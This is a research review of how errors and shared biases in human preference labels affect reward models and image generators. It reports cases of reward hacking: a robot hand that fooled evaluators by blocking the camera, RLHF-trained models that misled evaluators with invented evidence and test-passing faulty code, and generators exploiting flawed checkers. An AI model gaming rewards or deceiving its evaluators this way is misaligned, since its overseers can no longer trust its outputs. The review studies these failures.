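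The rate at which raters agree can't reveal a shared bias either. In the earlier example of seven and eight apples, raters with unbiased estimates were right 64% of the time, and raters who undercounted by one were right 42%. Two unbiased raters would agree on about 54% of choices, and two undercounting raters on about 51%. These rates are nearly identical, even though most raters are right in the first case and wrong in the second.

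Asking the same person twice helps separate taste from noise. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* showed each rater 30 pairs of paintings a second time, with at least ten other pairs in between. Individual raters repeated 78.3% to 93.3% of their answers. Stable taste can't explain the answers that changed, so even people who looked for more than 20 seconds gave somewhat noisy labels. Asking twice also doesn't reveal mistakes that a rater makes both times, such as overlooking the eighth apple.

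Narrower questions seem to produce more agreement in some studies but not in others. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six people saw a correct image and a misleading one, and judged only which matched the text. The researchers had designed the images so that one was clearly right. The raters' average agreement was 0.681 on weighted kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, but some pairs of raters reached 0.874 and others only 0.405. When Wiles and her co-authors asked which of two ordinary generated images matched the prompt better, alpha was between 0.39 and 0.60, lower than for their more detailed forms.

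### How many people stand behind each label

In some of the largest datasets, each label comes from one person. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) used ten annotators for each group of images in its test set, but only one for each of the 107,515 groups in its training set. In each training group, the annotator ranked four images, which gives six preference pairs. Overlooking a detail in one image, such as an apple, could affect up to three of those pairs.

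Its successor, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), used far more annotators, with 9 to 19 judging each pair. To qualify, they had to match the verdicts of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Convergence, the paper's measure of agreement, was 76.5%, up from 59.9% in the older dataset. The paper compares six preference datasets but lists such a figure for only these two. In an earlier review of 37 papers on image generation, Otani and colleagues found that none reported how well its raters agreed.

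Ma and colleagues trained their reward model only on annotated pairs with a confidence level above 95%. Filtering for agreement removes many accidental errors, but it favors differences that everyone can see and can discard useful evidence about subtler ones. If only one rater in five notices the extra apple and the rest guess, the vote splits about 60 to 40 and the pair is likely to drop out. But the pair stays in if nearly everyone picks the prettier image because nobody counted the apples.

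### What decides an overall choice

Parthasarathy and colleagues had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images to find out what matters to people. The raters gave an overall verdict and judged six qualities: beauty, style, visual flaws, anatomy, the arrangement of objects and whether the image contained the right objects. The overall verdict correlated strongly with every quality except the last.

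The simplest interpretation is that people care little about whether an image has the right objects. But both images may also have usually contained everything the prompt asked for, in which case this quality could seldom decide a choice. The other correlations may be too high, because someone who likes an image may rate it generously in every category. Each pair also had only one rater, so the study can't show whether others would have weighed the qualities the same way.

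Arrangement did correlate with the overall verdict, which suggests that misplaced objects are more likely than missing ones to lose an image votes. This is slightly surprising, because checking a spatial relation takes a lot of effort. But these raters, unlike those who only pick a favorite, had to answer a separate question about arrangement, which may have drawn their attention to errors they would otherwise have missed.

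### Audits of ordinary labels

Error rates are easier to measure when each item has a correct label. The best-known audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), examined ten widely used test sets. An algorithm used trained models' predictions to flag doubtful labels, and people then checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and at least 6% were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels the algorithm had not flagged.

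In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled a test in which models say whether a certain object is in a photograph. They found more label errors in some parts of the test than in others, and correcting the errors changed how models ranked. Random errors spread evenly over a test would mostly lower every model's score, but uneven errors can reward a model for the wrong behavior.

Neither audit gives an error rate for preference votes. Naming the main object in a photograph is easier than counting eight apples, and a preference has no correct answer to check against. The closest available figure for counting is the 8% of GeckoNum answers that differed from the most common answer. That figure includes disagreements over fried eggs, which aren't really errors, and leaves out any mistakes that most raters made.

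### Rare errors are easier to miss

Raters may also miss a larger share of errors as generators improve and errors become rarer. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rarely there, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, using a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

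People probably miss more targets when targets are rare because they stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that people also get used to pressing "no" and sometimes press it too fast. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect nearly disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted in harder displays, so hasty key presses don't explain all of it.

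Suppose the baggage figures apply to raters looking for a wrong count. If half of all pairs contained one, 93% of raters would notice it, but if only 1% of pairs did, 70% would. By the inverse-square rule described earlier, each flawed pair would then need about 1.8 times as many votes. To learn as much about counting from randomly chosen pairs, a developer would need almost 90 times as many votes, mostly because flawed pairs would be fifty times rarer.

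Raters would still miss fewer errors in total, with 35 missed per 1,000 pairs in the first case and 3 in the second. The prevalence effect therefore slows the removal of the last errors but doesn't cause earlier ones to return.

It is less certain that the effect is this strong in real rating work. People in the baggage experiments knew what they were looking for, while a rater asked for a preference may not be looking for errors at all. Raters also see two images side by side, and a difference between them can draw attention to a mistake. Errors were also still common in some recent studies. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, raters judged that 57% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed to match their prompts, compared with 21% for the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. Even the lower figure is far above the 1% target rate at which people missed so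 many targets in the laboratory. The effect should matter most for generators that are already good at a property and for prompts on which they seldom fail.

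## When does a rater's error become the model's error?

Raters mislabel many pairs, but a reward model learns from thousands of votes, so a single wrong vote barely changes it. Random errors fall in both directions and largely cancel out, but the effect of a bias shared by most raters doesn't shrink as votes accumulate. The most harmful errors involve flaws in the output that raters cannot see and the generator can learn to produce, because training then makes those flaws more common.

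### Seven apples or eight

The two images of apples show the difference between random error and shared bias. As before, raters glance at both images and pick the one that seems nearer to seven apples. With a Weber fraction of 0.15, their estimates for the correct image, A, follow a bell curve with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.05, and their estimates for the other image, B, have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.2.

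A rater is right when B is further from seven than A is. In terms of squared distances, the condition is

(B − 7)² − (A − 7)² = (B − A)(A + B − 14) > 0

The product is positive when both factors have the same sign. B − A is positive when the image with eight apples looks fuller, and A + B − 14 is positive when the two estimates average more than seven. Each factor has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(1.05² + 1.2²), or about 1.59, so each is positive 73.5% of the time. If they were independent, they would have the same sign about 61% of the time (0.735² + 0.265²). Their correlation of 0.13 raises this to the 64% mentioned earlier.

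If every rater underestimates by 10%, the means fall to 6.3 and 7.2, and the standard deviations to 0.945 and 1.08. The image with eight apples still looks fuller 73.5% of the time. But the estimates now tend to average less than seven, because A + B − 14 has a mean of −0.5 and is positive only 36.4% of the time. If the factors were independent, they would have the same sign with probability 0.735 × 0.364 + 0.265 × 0.636, or about 0.44. The correlation again adds about three points, so each rater is right 47% of the time.

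| Number of raters voting | Majority is right, no shared bias | Majority is right, all underestimate by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 47% |
| 5 | 75% | 44% |
| 25 | 93% | 38% |
| 101 | Over 99% | 26% |
| 1,001 | Over 99% | 2% |

A single biased rater performs close to chance, but a majority vote among 1,001 raters with the same bias picks the wrong image 98% of the time. The vote becomes more likely to be wrong than right once the raters' shared underestimate exceeds about 8%.

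Whether the bias does harm depends on how many apples the wrong image shows. If it shows six, the same 10% bias helps the raters, who pick the correct image 74% of the time instead of 61%. They also prefer eight apples to nine, by 64% to 36%. So when the prompt asks for seven apples, these raters like eight best, and a generator trained on their votes would learn to draw one too many. The laboratory results don't show how large real raters' bias is, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict an error rate.

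### How a model can do better than its teachers

Many preference pairs have only one vote, so the reward model has to pool votes across pairs. Pooling works much like a majority vote if the model can detect what the pairs have in common, such as the number of objects.

In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved that a learner can recover a rule from examples even if some labels are flipped at random, as long as the flip rate ε is below one half. Right labels then outnumber wrong ones by a fraction 1 − 2ε of the total, and the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². For raters who are wrong 36% of the time, that fraction is 0.28, so they need to supply about 13 times as many labels as perfect raters would.

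The generator can end up far more accurate than the raters, because training turns a small difference in score into a large difference in behavior. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is β times a measure of drift called the KL divergence. In the ideal case, where training finds the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, the result is

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

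A 64% vote for seven apples gives a score gap of about 0.57. If β is 0.1 and the generator initially draws seven and eight equally often, it ends up drawing seven about 300 times as often as eight, or 99.7% of the time. The same formula amplifies the biased vote, in which raters favour eight by 53% to 47%. The gap is only 0.13, but the generator ends up drawing eight apples 78% of the time. Both results assume that the reward model can tell seven apples from eight.

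Experiments have long shown that neural networks can tolerate random labelling errors. In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The classifiers still recognised more than 90% of new digits. The random labels were spread evenly over the ten possible digits, so the right label remained slightly more common than any other.

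In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a harder version, called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, whose mistakes were not random. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 outperformed its teacher, and with a training method that reinforced its own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. It had already learned a lot about these tasks in pretraining, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do. The gains were much smaller for predicting human preferences, where the stronger model usually closed only about a tenth of the gap between its teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it reached with correct labels.

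### Newer tests with noisy labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar pattern for random errors in preference data. It replaced some of the labels in a dataset of rated chatbot answers with arbitrary ones. With a quarter of the labels replaced, the reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better answer. That score was close to the one it got without noise. With half replaced, it scored 0.757. The second result is consistent with Angluin and Laird's limit of one half, because an arbitrary label is sometimes right by chance, so replacing half of the labels makes fewer than half of them wrong.

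Systematic calibration errors hardly affected the reward model in the same study. An error that all raters share can do little harm if it doesn't change which output they prefer. For example, a rater who scores every answer one point too high still ranks the answers correctly.

If developers know how often labels are flipped, they can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With L for the usual training loss on a pair, the corrected loss is

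[(1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) − ε × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss on the true labels. At a flip rate of one half, the denominator is zero, so the model can learn nothing. The guide suggests that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise, but the rate is 36% when raters glance at seven and eight apples. The formula assumes one flip rate for all pairs. Raters who underestimate by 10% are wrong about 53% of the time when the other image has eight apples and 26% of the time when it has six, so no single rate would correct their votes.

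A large reward model may also fail to average out raters' errors, because it can memorize individual wrong labels instead of learning the overall pattern. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that this happens in practice and that training the generator then amplifies the errors. It estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgments on chatbot answers, are noisy. Some of those labels may reflect reasonable disagreement about which answer is better rather than mistakes.

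The evidence is richest for checked rewards, which researchers can corrupt by a known amount. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors, mostly on mathematics. In the simplest theory, errors shrink the training signal by a factor of

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If both shares equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for flipped labels. The theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative. In one of the studies, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. A language model trained on these rewards still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, and it reached 75.9% when all the rewards were right.

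Another model in that study collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, so the theory is incomplete. Gupta and Joshi also find that random errors can lower a model's final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a penalty for drift. The odds formula suggests why the penalty matters. Noise shrinks the score gap, and with the same β, a smaller gap makes the generator favor the higher-scoring output less strongly, however long it trains.

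Studies disagree about how much noise is safe. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models did almost as well with up to 30% of the answers replaced, but some got clearly worse at 50%. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no safe level, with measurable losses at 20–30%. They also used the model's own wrong answers, so the type of noise doesn't explain the disagreement. Part of the disagreement may be about wording. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang's models lost an average of 1.5 percentage points with 10% of the answers wrong, which another researcher could describe as close to the result without noise.

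### When the errors follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with patterned ones in the same task in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, which a program can check perfectly, but gave the checker specific faults. One version accepted any answer within 10% of the true value, much as a rater who only glances accepts eight apples as seven.

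| Checker used in training | Correct answers afterwards, OLMo3-7B | Correct answers afterwards, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing the word "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% |

Before training, the two models got 16.2% and 20.6% right. The checker that accepted near misses helped them improve at first, but by about the fiftieth of 500 training steps it was accepting almost everything. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so there was little left to learn from. With preference pairs, one image would still have to win each comparison even at this stage, so votes would go to whichever image was better in some other way.

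Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only if they were slightly too high, or only if they were slightly too low. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training than the symmetrical one, but it produced worse models, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that it systematically pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate. Raters who undercount apples also err in one direction, and their error rate at the start of training would likewise be a poor guide to the damage to the model.

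These experiments used a program and an arithmetic task, so they don't establish how large the effect would be with people and pictures. They do show that the pattern of errors matters more than their number, which is also Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion from the wider literature.

Patterned errors are also difficult to remove afterwards. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used robot-control tasks to simulate raters whose mistakes depended on features of the behavior they were judging. Existing methods for filtering out bad labels had trouble detecting these mistakes. A filter that looks for votes that disagree with the majority would have the same trouble with undercounted apples, because most of the votes are wrong.

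### Errors that training can exploit

So far the images have stayed fixed while raters judged them, but in training the generator changes in response to the scores. An error that is rare at first can become common if images containing it score highly, and raters cannot correct an error they cannot see.

The best-known example is the robot hand that Casper and his co-authors cite as a case of missing evidence. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects and that human evaluators judged from video clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The flat video gave the evaluators few depth cues, which made it hard to tell this position from a real grip. Each time they approved such a clip, the reward model learned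 to score the position highly, and training made the robot use it more often.

This is a perceptual limit in the strict sense. Additional evaluators would have seen the same misleading picture, and looking longer would probably not have helped. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Nartker and colleagues recommend this kind of change to the display when the limit is truly perceptual.

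A model can learn to exploit a rater's error only if its outputs trigger that error during training. In the arithmetic experiments, training on the checker that accepted "python" ruined both models in the table, but a third model never wrote the word during training and learned almost normally. The error also has to be rewarded reliably. When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, the models no longer learned to exploit it. By analogy, training may not favor a flaw that only some raters overlook, because the other raters vote against it.

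When a rater makes an error reliably and the model can easily find it, the results can be extreme. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model trained on the verdicts of another AI model, which tended to approve answers that opened with phrases typical of careful reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

### Do trained models learn to mislead people?

A reward model is easier to fool than a person, who can look at the output again. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder for people to detect, by comparing human evaluators' judgments of outputs from the same model before and after training.

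In one task, Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. The researchers trained the model with two different reward models. One was specific to the task and imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and the other had learned general preferences from votes on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena).

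The other task was programming. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Evaluators then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The study used 35 evaluators for the reading task and 10 for programming, and paid them more for correct judgments.

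| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 in programming. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. Random mistakes alone can't explain that, so the arguments must have pulled people towards the wrong answer.

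The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented evidence that people found more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. When the researchers trained a model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

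The evaluators mainly lacked time and understanding. A passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed of about 250 words a minute, five times as long as they had. Every sentence was legible, so the study tests quick judgment in general and provides only indirect evidence about eyesight.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the study and found problems in its code. On the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't check whether an answer was correct. The language model saw only the beginning of each passage during training, and in about 86–88% of cases that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In those cases neither model could identify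 the right answer, so training could teach the language model little except how to sound convincing.

The three researchers repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original effect therefore depended partly on the choice of model or on the prompts.

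Wen and his co-authors replied to the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, in its forum version. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real people with limited time cannot check a long article against every answer. They added that many developers cut long texts short to save computing power, and they stood by their claim that the deception was unintended.

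The reply has some force, because a hurried rater may judge an argument without checking the passage. But a rater who reads a tenth of the passage still passes on some information about the correct answer, and a reward model could learn from it over many votes. A reward model without the passage has nothing to check the argument against. When the passage was available, the model learned to give correct answers. The original training was therefore closer to a ceiling, where no information gets through, than to a case where a little does.

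The critique does not refute all of the original findings. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests on people. In the original tests, the evaluators did have the passage, and the trained model's arguments fooled them more often. In the programming task, the limits on text length were less severe, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if those limits accounted for most of the effect. It remains uncertain how often ordinary training, with the evidence available, produces a model that misleads people.

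### Confident wording

A model's tone can mislead raters even if the model has never trained on their votes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Paid online raters then marked the errors in each answer. To estimate the true rate of each type of error, the researchers checked 300 examples per type themselves.

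The raters missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the experts found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Trusting confident answers too much is a bias that most raters share.

Raters' overall impression of an answer also affected how they judged specific errors. Some answers in the study belonged to a different question, which made them irrelevant but no less factual than the rest. Raters marked them as less factual anyway, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the question. Asking directly about one property therefore doesn't completely isolate it. A rater asked whether an image has seven apples might be more inclined to say yes if the image is beautiful.

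Answers that raters found more assertive also received higher marks for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Training on such marks could make a model more assertive without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found early evidence of this in Llama 2, which was trained extensively on human feedback and sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters considered equally good. But the models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the training was responsible.

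### Distorted objects in generated images

Image generators can also exploit their rewards. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. These included Human Preference Score, a reward model trained on people's choices; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of the preference score and the detector.

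Each reward had its own side effects. The preference score led to oversaturated colours, and the detector led to simple scenes centred on the objects. But the same type of flaw appeared with all four rewards: bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one image, a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images in which people had judged one image free of such distortions and the other distorted. A good reward should score the undistorted image higher. Human Preference Score did so in 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance, and ImageReward in 68%, counting ties as half. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs.

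People had sorted these images, so the distortions were visible to anyone who looked for them. Raters choosing a favorite at a glance may still have overlooked or tolerated them, which would help explain the preference score's low accuracy. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the detector doesn't use anyone's preferences and it missed the distortions too. It checks whether a racket is present and doesn't penalize a bent one.

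Hong and colleagues then asked a vision-language model whether images contained unrealistic flaws, using about 200 labelled images to refine its instructions. Its answers favoured the undistorted image in 80% of the test pairs. Adding these answers to the preference reward raised the smaller generator's realism score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered its beauty score from 0.61 to 0.55. The small set of labels on this specific question supplied information that a far larger set of general preference votes had not.

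## Do reward models trained on human preferences learn to count and to judge position?

Widely used reward models are unreliable at checking exact numbers and positions, and the older ones judge position no better than chance. But their weaknesses don't match those of human eyesight very well, and similar models learn to count and to judge position when their training pairs test those skills directly.

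Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies. Su and colleagues gave reward models one image with two captions, and Tang, Feng and colleagues gave them one prompt with two images (*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*).

### One image, two captions

For the caption test described earlier, Su and colleagues adapted several existing test sets so that each image has one true and one false caption. WhatsUp covers position, with captions such as "A is above B". CV-Bench has separate parts on spatial relations and counting, and CountBench covers counting up to ten. One part of SugarCrepe swaps attributes between objects, as in "a black cat and a white dog" and "a white cat and a black dog".

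The researchers tested ImageReward, HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between images. They also tested two models without preference training: CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the true caption scored higher. Guessing would give 50%.

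| Model | Position (WhatsUp) | Position (CV-Bench) | Counting (CV-Bench) | Counting (CountBench) | Swapped attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.9 | 53.5 | 57.8 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| ImageReward | 52.0 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 63.4 | 83.9 |
| PickScore | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 |
| HPSv2 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 56.2 | 79.9 | 67.0 |
| HPSv3 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 62.7 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.0 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 85.9 | 95.7 |

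The three older reward models perform at chance on position, but so does CLIP, which was not trained on human votes. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and ImageReward builds on a similar model called BLIP. Models of this type tend to ignore word order, so they represent "a lamp left of a vase" and "a vase left of a lamp" in nearly the same way. Even perfect votes might not have taught them position, so their failure is weak evidence about the raters.

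The counting results depend heavily on the test. HPSv3 scores 62.7% on one and 87.2% on the other, so the choice of images and false numbers must matter. The study doesn't report accuracy for each number separately, so readers can't check whether errors rise sharply at five.

### What changes during preference training

HPSv3 is more informative because it started from a vision-language model that was already good at these tasks. Su and colleagues take that model to be Qwen2.5-VL-7B and conclude that preference training weakened its abilities. On WhatsUp, for example, Qwen's accuracy is 97.0%, while HPSv3's is 85.9%.

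However, Ma and colleagues write that they built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL-7B, the previous version. MizzenAI, the company behind HPSv3, published a training configuration that lists the same model. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference between the two versions of Qwen.

For a cleaner comparison, Su's group also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on about 120,000 of ImageReward's preference pairs and tested it before and after. They repeated the experiment with SmolVLM2, a model of similar size but different design. The next table shows the differences in percentage points. The HPSv3 column uses the study's own figures, which differ slightly from the rounded scores above.

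| Test | HPSv3 compared with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-2B, after training | SmolVLM2, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting (CountBench) | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Counting (CV-Bench) | −7.8 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| Position (CV-Bench) | −10.2 | −8.4 | −13.5 |
| Position (WhatsUp) | −11.0 | −18.0 | −16.6 |
| Swapped attributes | −23.5 | −9.0 | −11.9 |

Counting declined least in all three comparisons. If raters' eyesight had caused the losses, counting should have declined most, because people have trouble telling seven apples from eight at a glance but can easily see whether the cat or the dog is black. They are also good at judging a single relation between two objects, as Yuan's participants were with the two circles.

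The flat counting scores are still compatible with raters who never count, because votes that contain no information about number would leave a model's counting roughly unchanged. But the limits of raters' perception can't explain why the model got worse at things raters see easily. The model may instead have forgotten skills it didn't need for predicting votes, or it may have learned to score images by their looks because raters based most of their votes on looks.

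One of Su's experiments shows that the training method affects how much visual understanding a reward model keeps. Reward models usually get a new output layer that turns the model's internal representation into a score. The researchers instead asked the model whether each picture was "a good image of" the prompt, and trained the probability of "Yes" to fit the same votes. The resulting model kept most of its visual understanding but predicted preferences about two points less accurately. Since both methods used the same votes, much of the loss under the usual method must come from how the model learned from them.

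Gentler versions of the usual method didn't solve the problem. Changing fewer of the model's weights helped only a little, and averaging the trained weights with the original ones didn't help at all. The loss appeared early in training, so training for too long is unlikely to be the cause.

### How far to trust the comparison

The models started at different levels on different tests, which makes their losses harder to compare. Qwen3-2B began at 60.4% on CV-Bench counting, so it could lose only about ten points before reaching chance. On WhatsUp it began at 91.2% and could lose 41. As a share of its margin over chance, it lost 13% on CV-Bench counting, 21% on swapped attributes and 44% on WhatsUp, so the order holds for this model. It holds less well for HPSv3, whose margin is 38% smaller than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's on CV-Bench counting but only about a quarter smaller on the two position tests.

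A more serious complication is that the test compares captions, while ordinary preference training compares two images under the same prompt. Suppose the reward model adds half a point to every image whenever the prompt says "eight apples". In training, the half point cancels when one image's score is subtracted from the other's, so no vote can correct it. In a caption test it doesn't cancel, because only one of the two captions says "eight apples". A reward model can therefore rank images correctly and still fail the caption test, so the test may overstate the damage.

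### Votes that follow looks

More direct evidence suggests that beauty decides many votes. Ma and colleagues asked HPSv3's raters to weigh beauty, the match to the prompt and overall coherence in a single vote. Predicting these votes without looking at the prompt is one way to estimate how much beauty matters. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes the LAION aesthetic predictor, which scores an image's beauty without using the prompt.

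In Ma's comparison, this predictor agreed with 76.8% of the human choices in HPSv2's test set. CLIP, which compares the image with the prompt, agreed with 65.1%. HPSv2 itself reached 83.3%, so a model that doesn't use the prompt achieved about four fifths of HPSv2's margin over chance. On HPSv3's newer test set, the aesthetic predictor reached 59.9% and HPSv3 76.9%, so appearance alone explains less of the human preferences there.

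These figures may exaggerate the influence of beauty, because better generators tend to produce images that are both prettier and more accurate. The predictor can therefore pick the image the rater preferred even when the rater chose it for its accuracy.

Photographs of faces avoid this problem, because neither face is a more accurate image than the other. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces. Participants were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. They did so even when asked to judge "image fidelity/quality", and the tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. People who spent longer on the survey showed somewhat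 less bias, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

The researchers then edited 100 faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, and ran reward models on the resulting 16,000 images. The correlation between added attractiveness and a model's score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1 (an updated HPSv2), 0.64 for PickScore and 0.52 for HPSv3, but only 0.30 for ImageReward. Mannering and colleagues suggest that the raters' instructions may explain the difference. PickScore's raters were told to click the image they personally preferred, while ImageReward's instructions put more emphasis on fidelity and how well the image matched the text. This explanation is a guess, because the reward models also differ in design and training images.

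Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't separate beauty from correctness. HPSv3 was trained on about ten times as many pairs as ImageReward, yet its scores still follow attractiveness more closely. Ban and colleagues, who used about five million votes, write that their preference reward "does not explicitly monitor the prompt adherence".

### Pairs that share an image

Su and colleagues tried to separate the two by changing what the pairs have in common. They split a reward model's score for image x and prompt c into two parts:

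r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

The first part, a(x), is the image's average score over all prompts. It captures qualities that raise the score regardless of the prompt, such as lighting. The second part, m(x, c), is the rest of the score and measures how well the image matches this prompt.

With an ordinary preference pair, training depends on the sum of two differences:

[a(chosen) − a(rejected)] + [m(chosen, c) − m(rejected, c)]

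Suppose a rater picks the prettier image even though it has eight apples instead of seven. The model can fit that vote by raising a for the prettier image, without learning anything about number.

If a pair instead has one image and two captions, a(x) cancels:

[a(x) + m(x, true)] − [a(x) + m(x, false)] = m(x, true) − m(x, false)

The model can no longer rely on the lighting, so it has to judge which caption fits the image. If false captions sounded odd, it could still choose the correct one without using the image, but a caption that gives one apple too many sounds as natural as the correct one.

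The researchers made 37,444 of these shared-image pairs, which they call CrossPairs, from existing datasets. In 10,318 of them, the count in the false caption was off by one. In another 16,376, the false caption reversed a spatial relation, for example by changing "left" to "right". The rest swapped colours or other attributes between objects. The team then mixed these pairs with the 120,000 preference pairs and trained Qwen3-2B again.

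| Test | Before training | Preference pairs only | With shared-image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human preferences | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Counting (CV-Bench) | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| Counting (CountBench) | 82.8% | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| Position (WhatsUp) | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% |
| Position (CV-Bench) | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| Swapped attributes | 93.4% | 84.4% | 91.9% |

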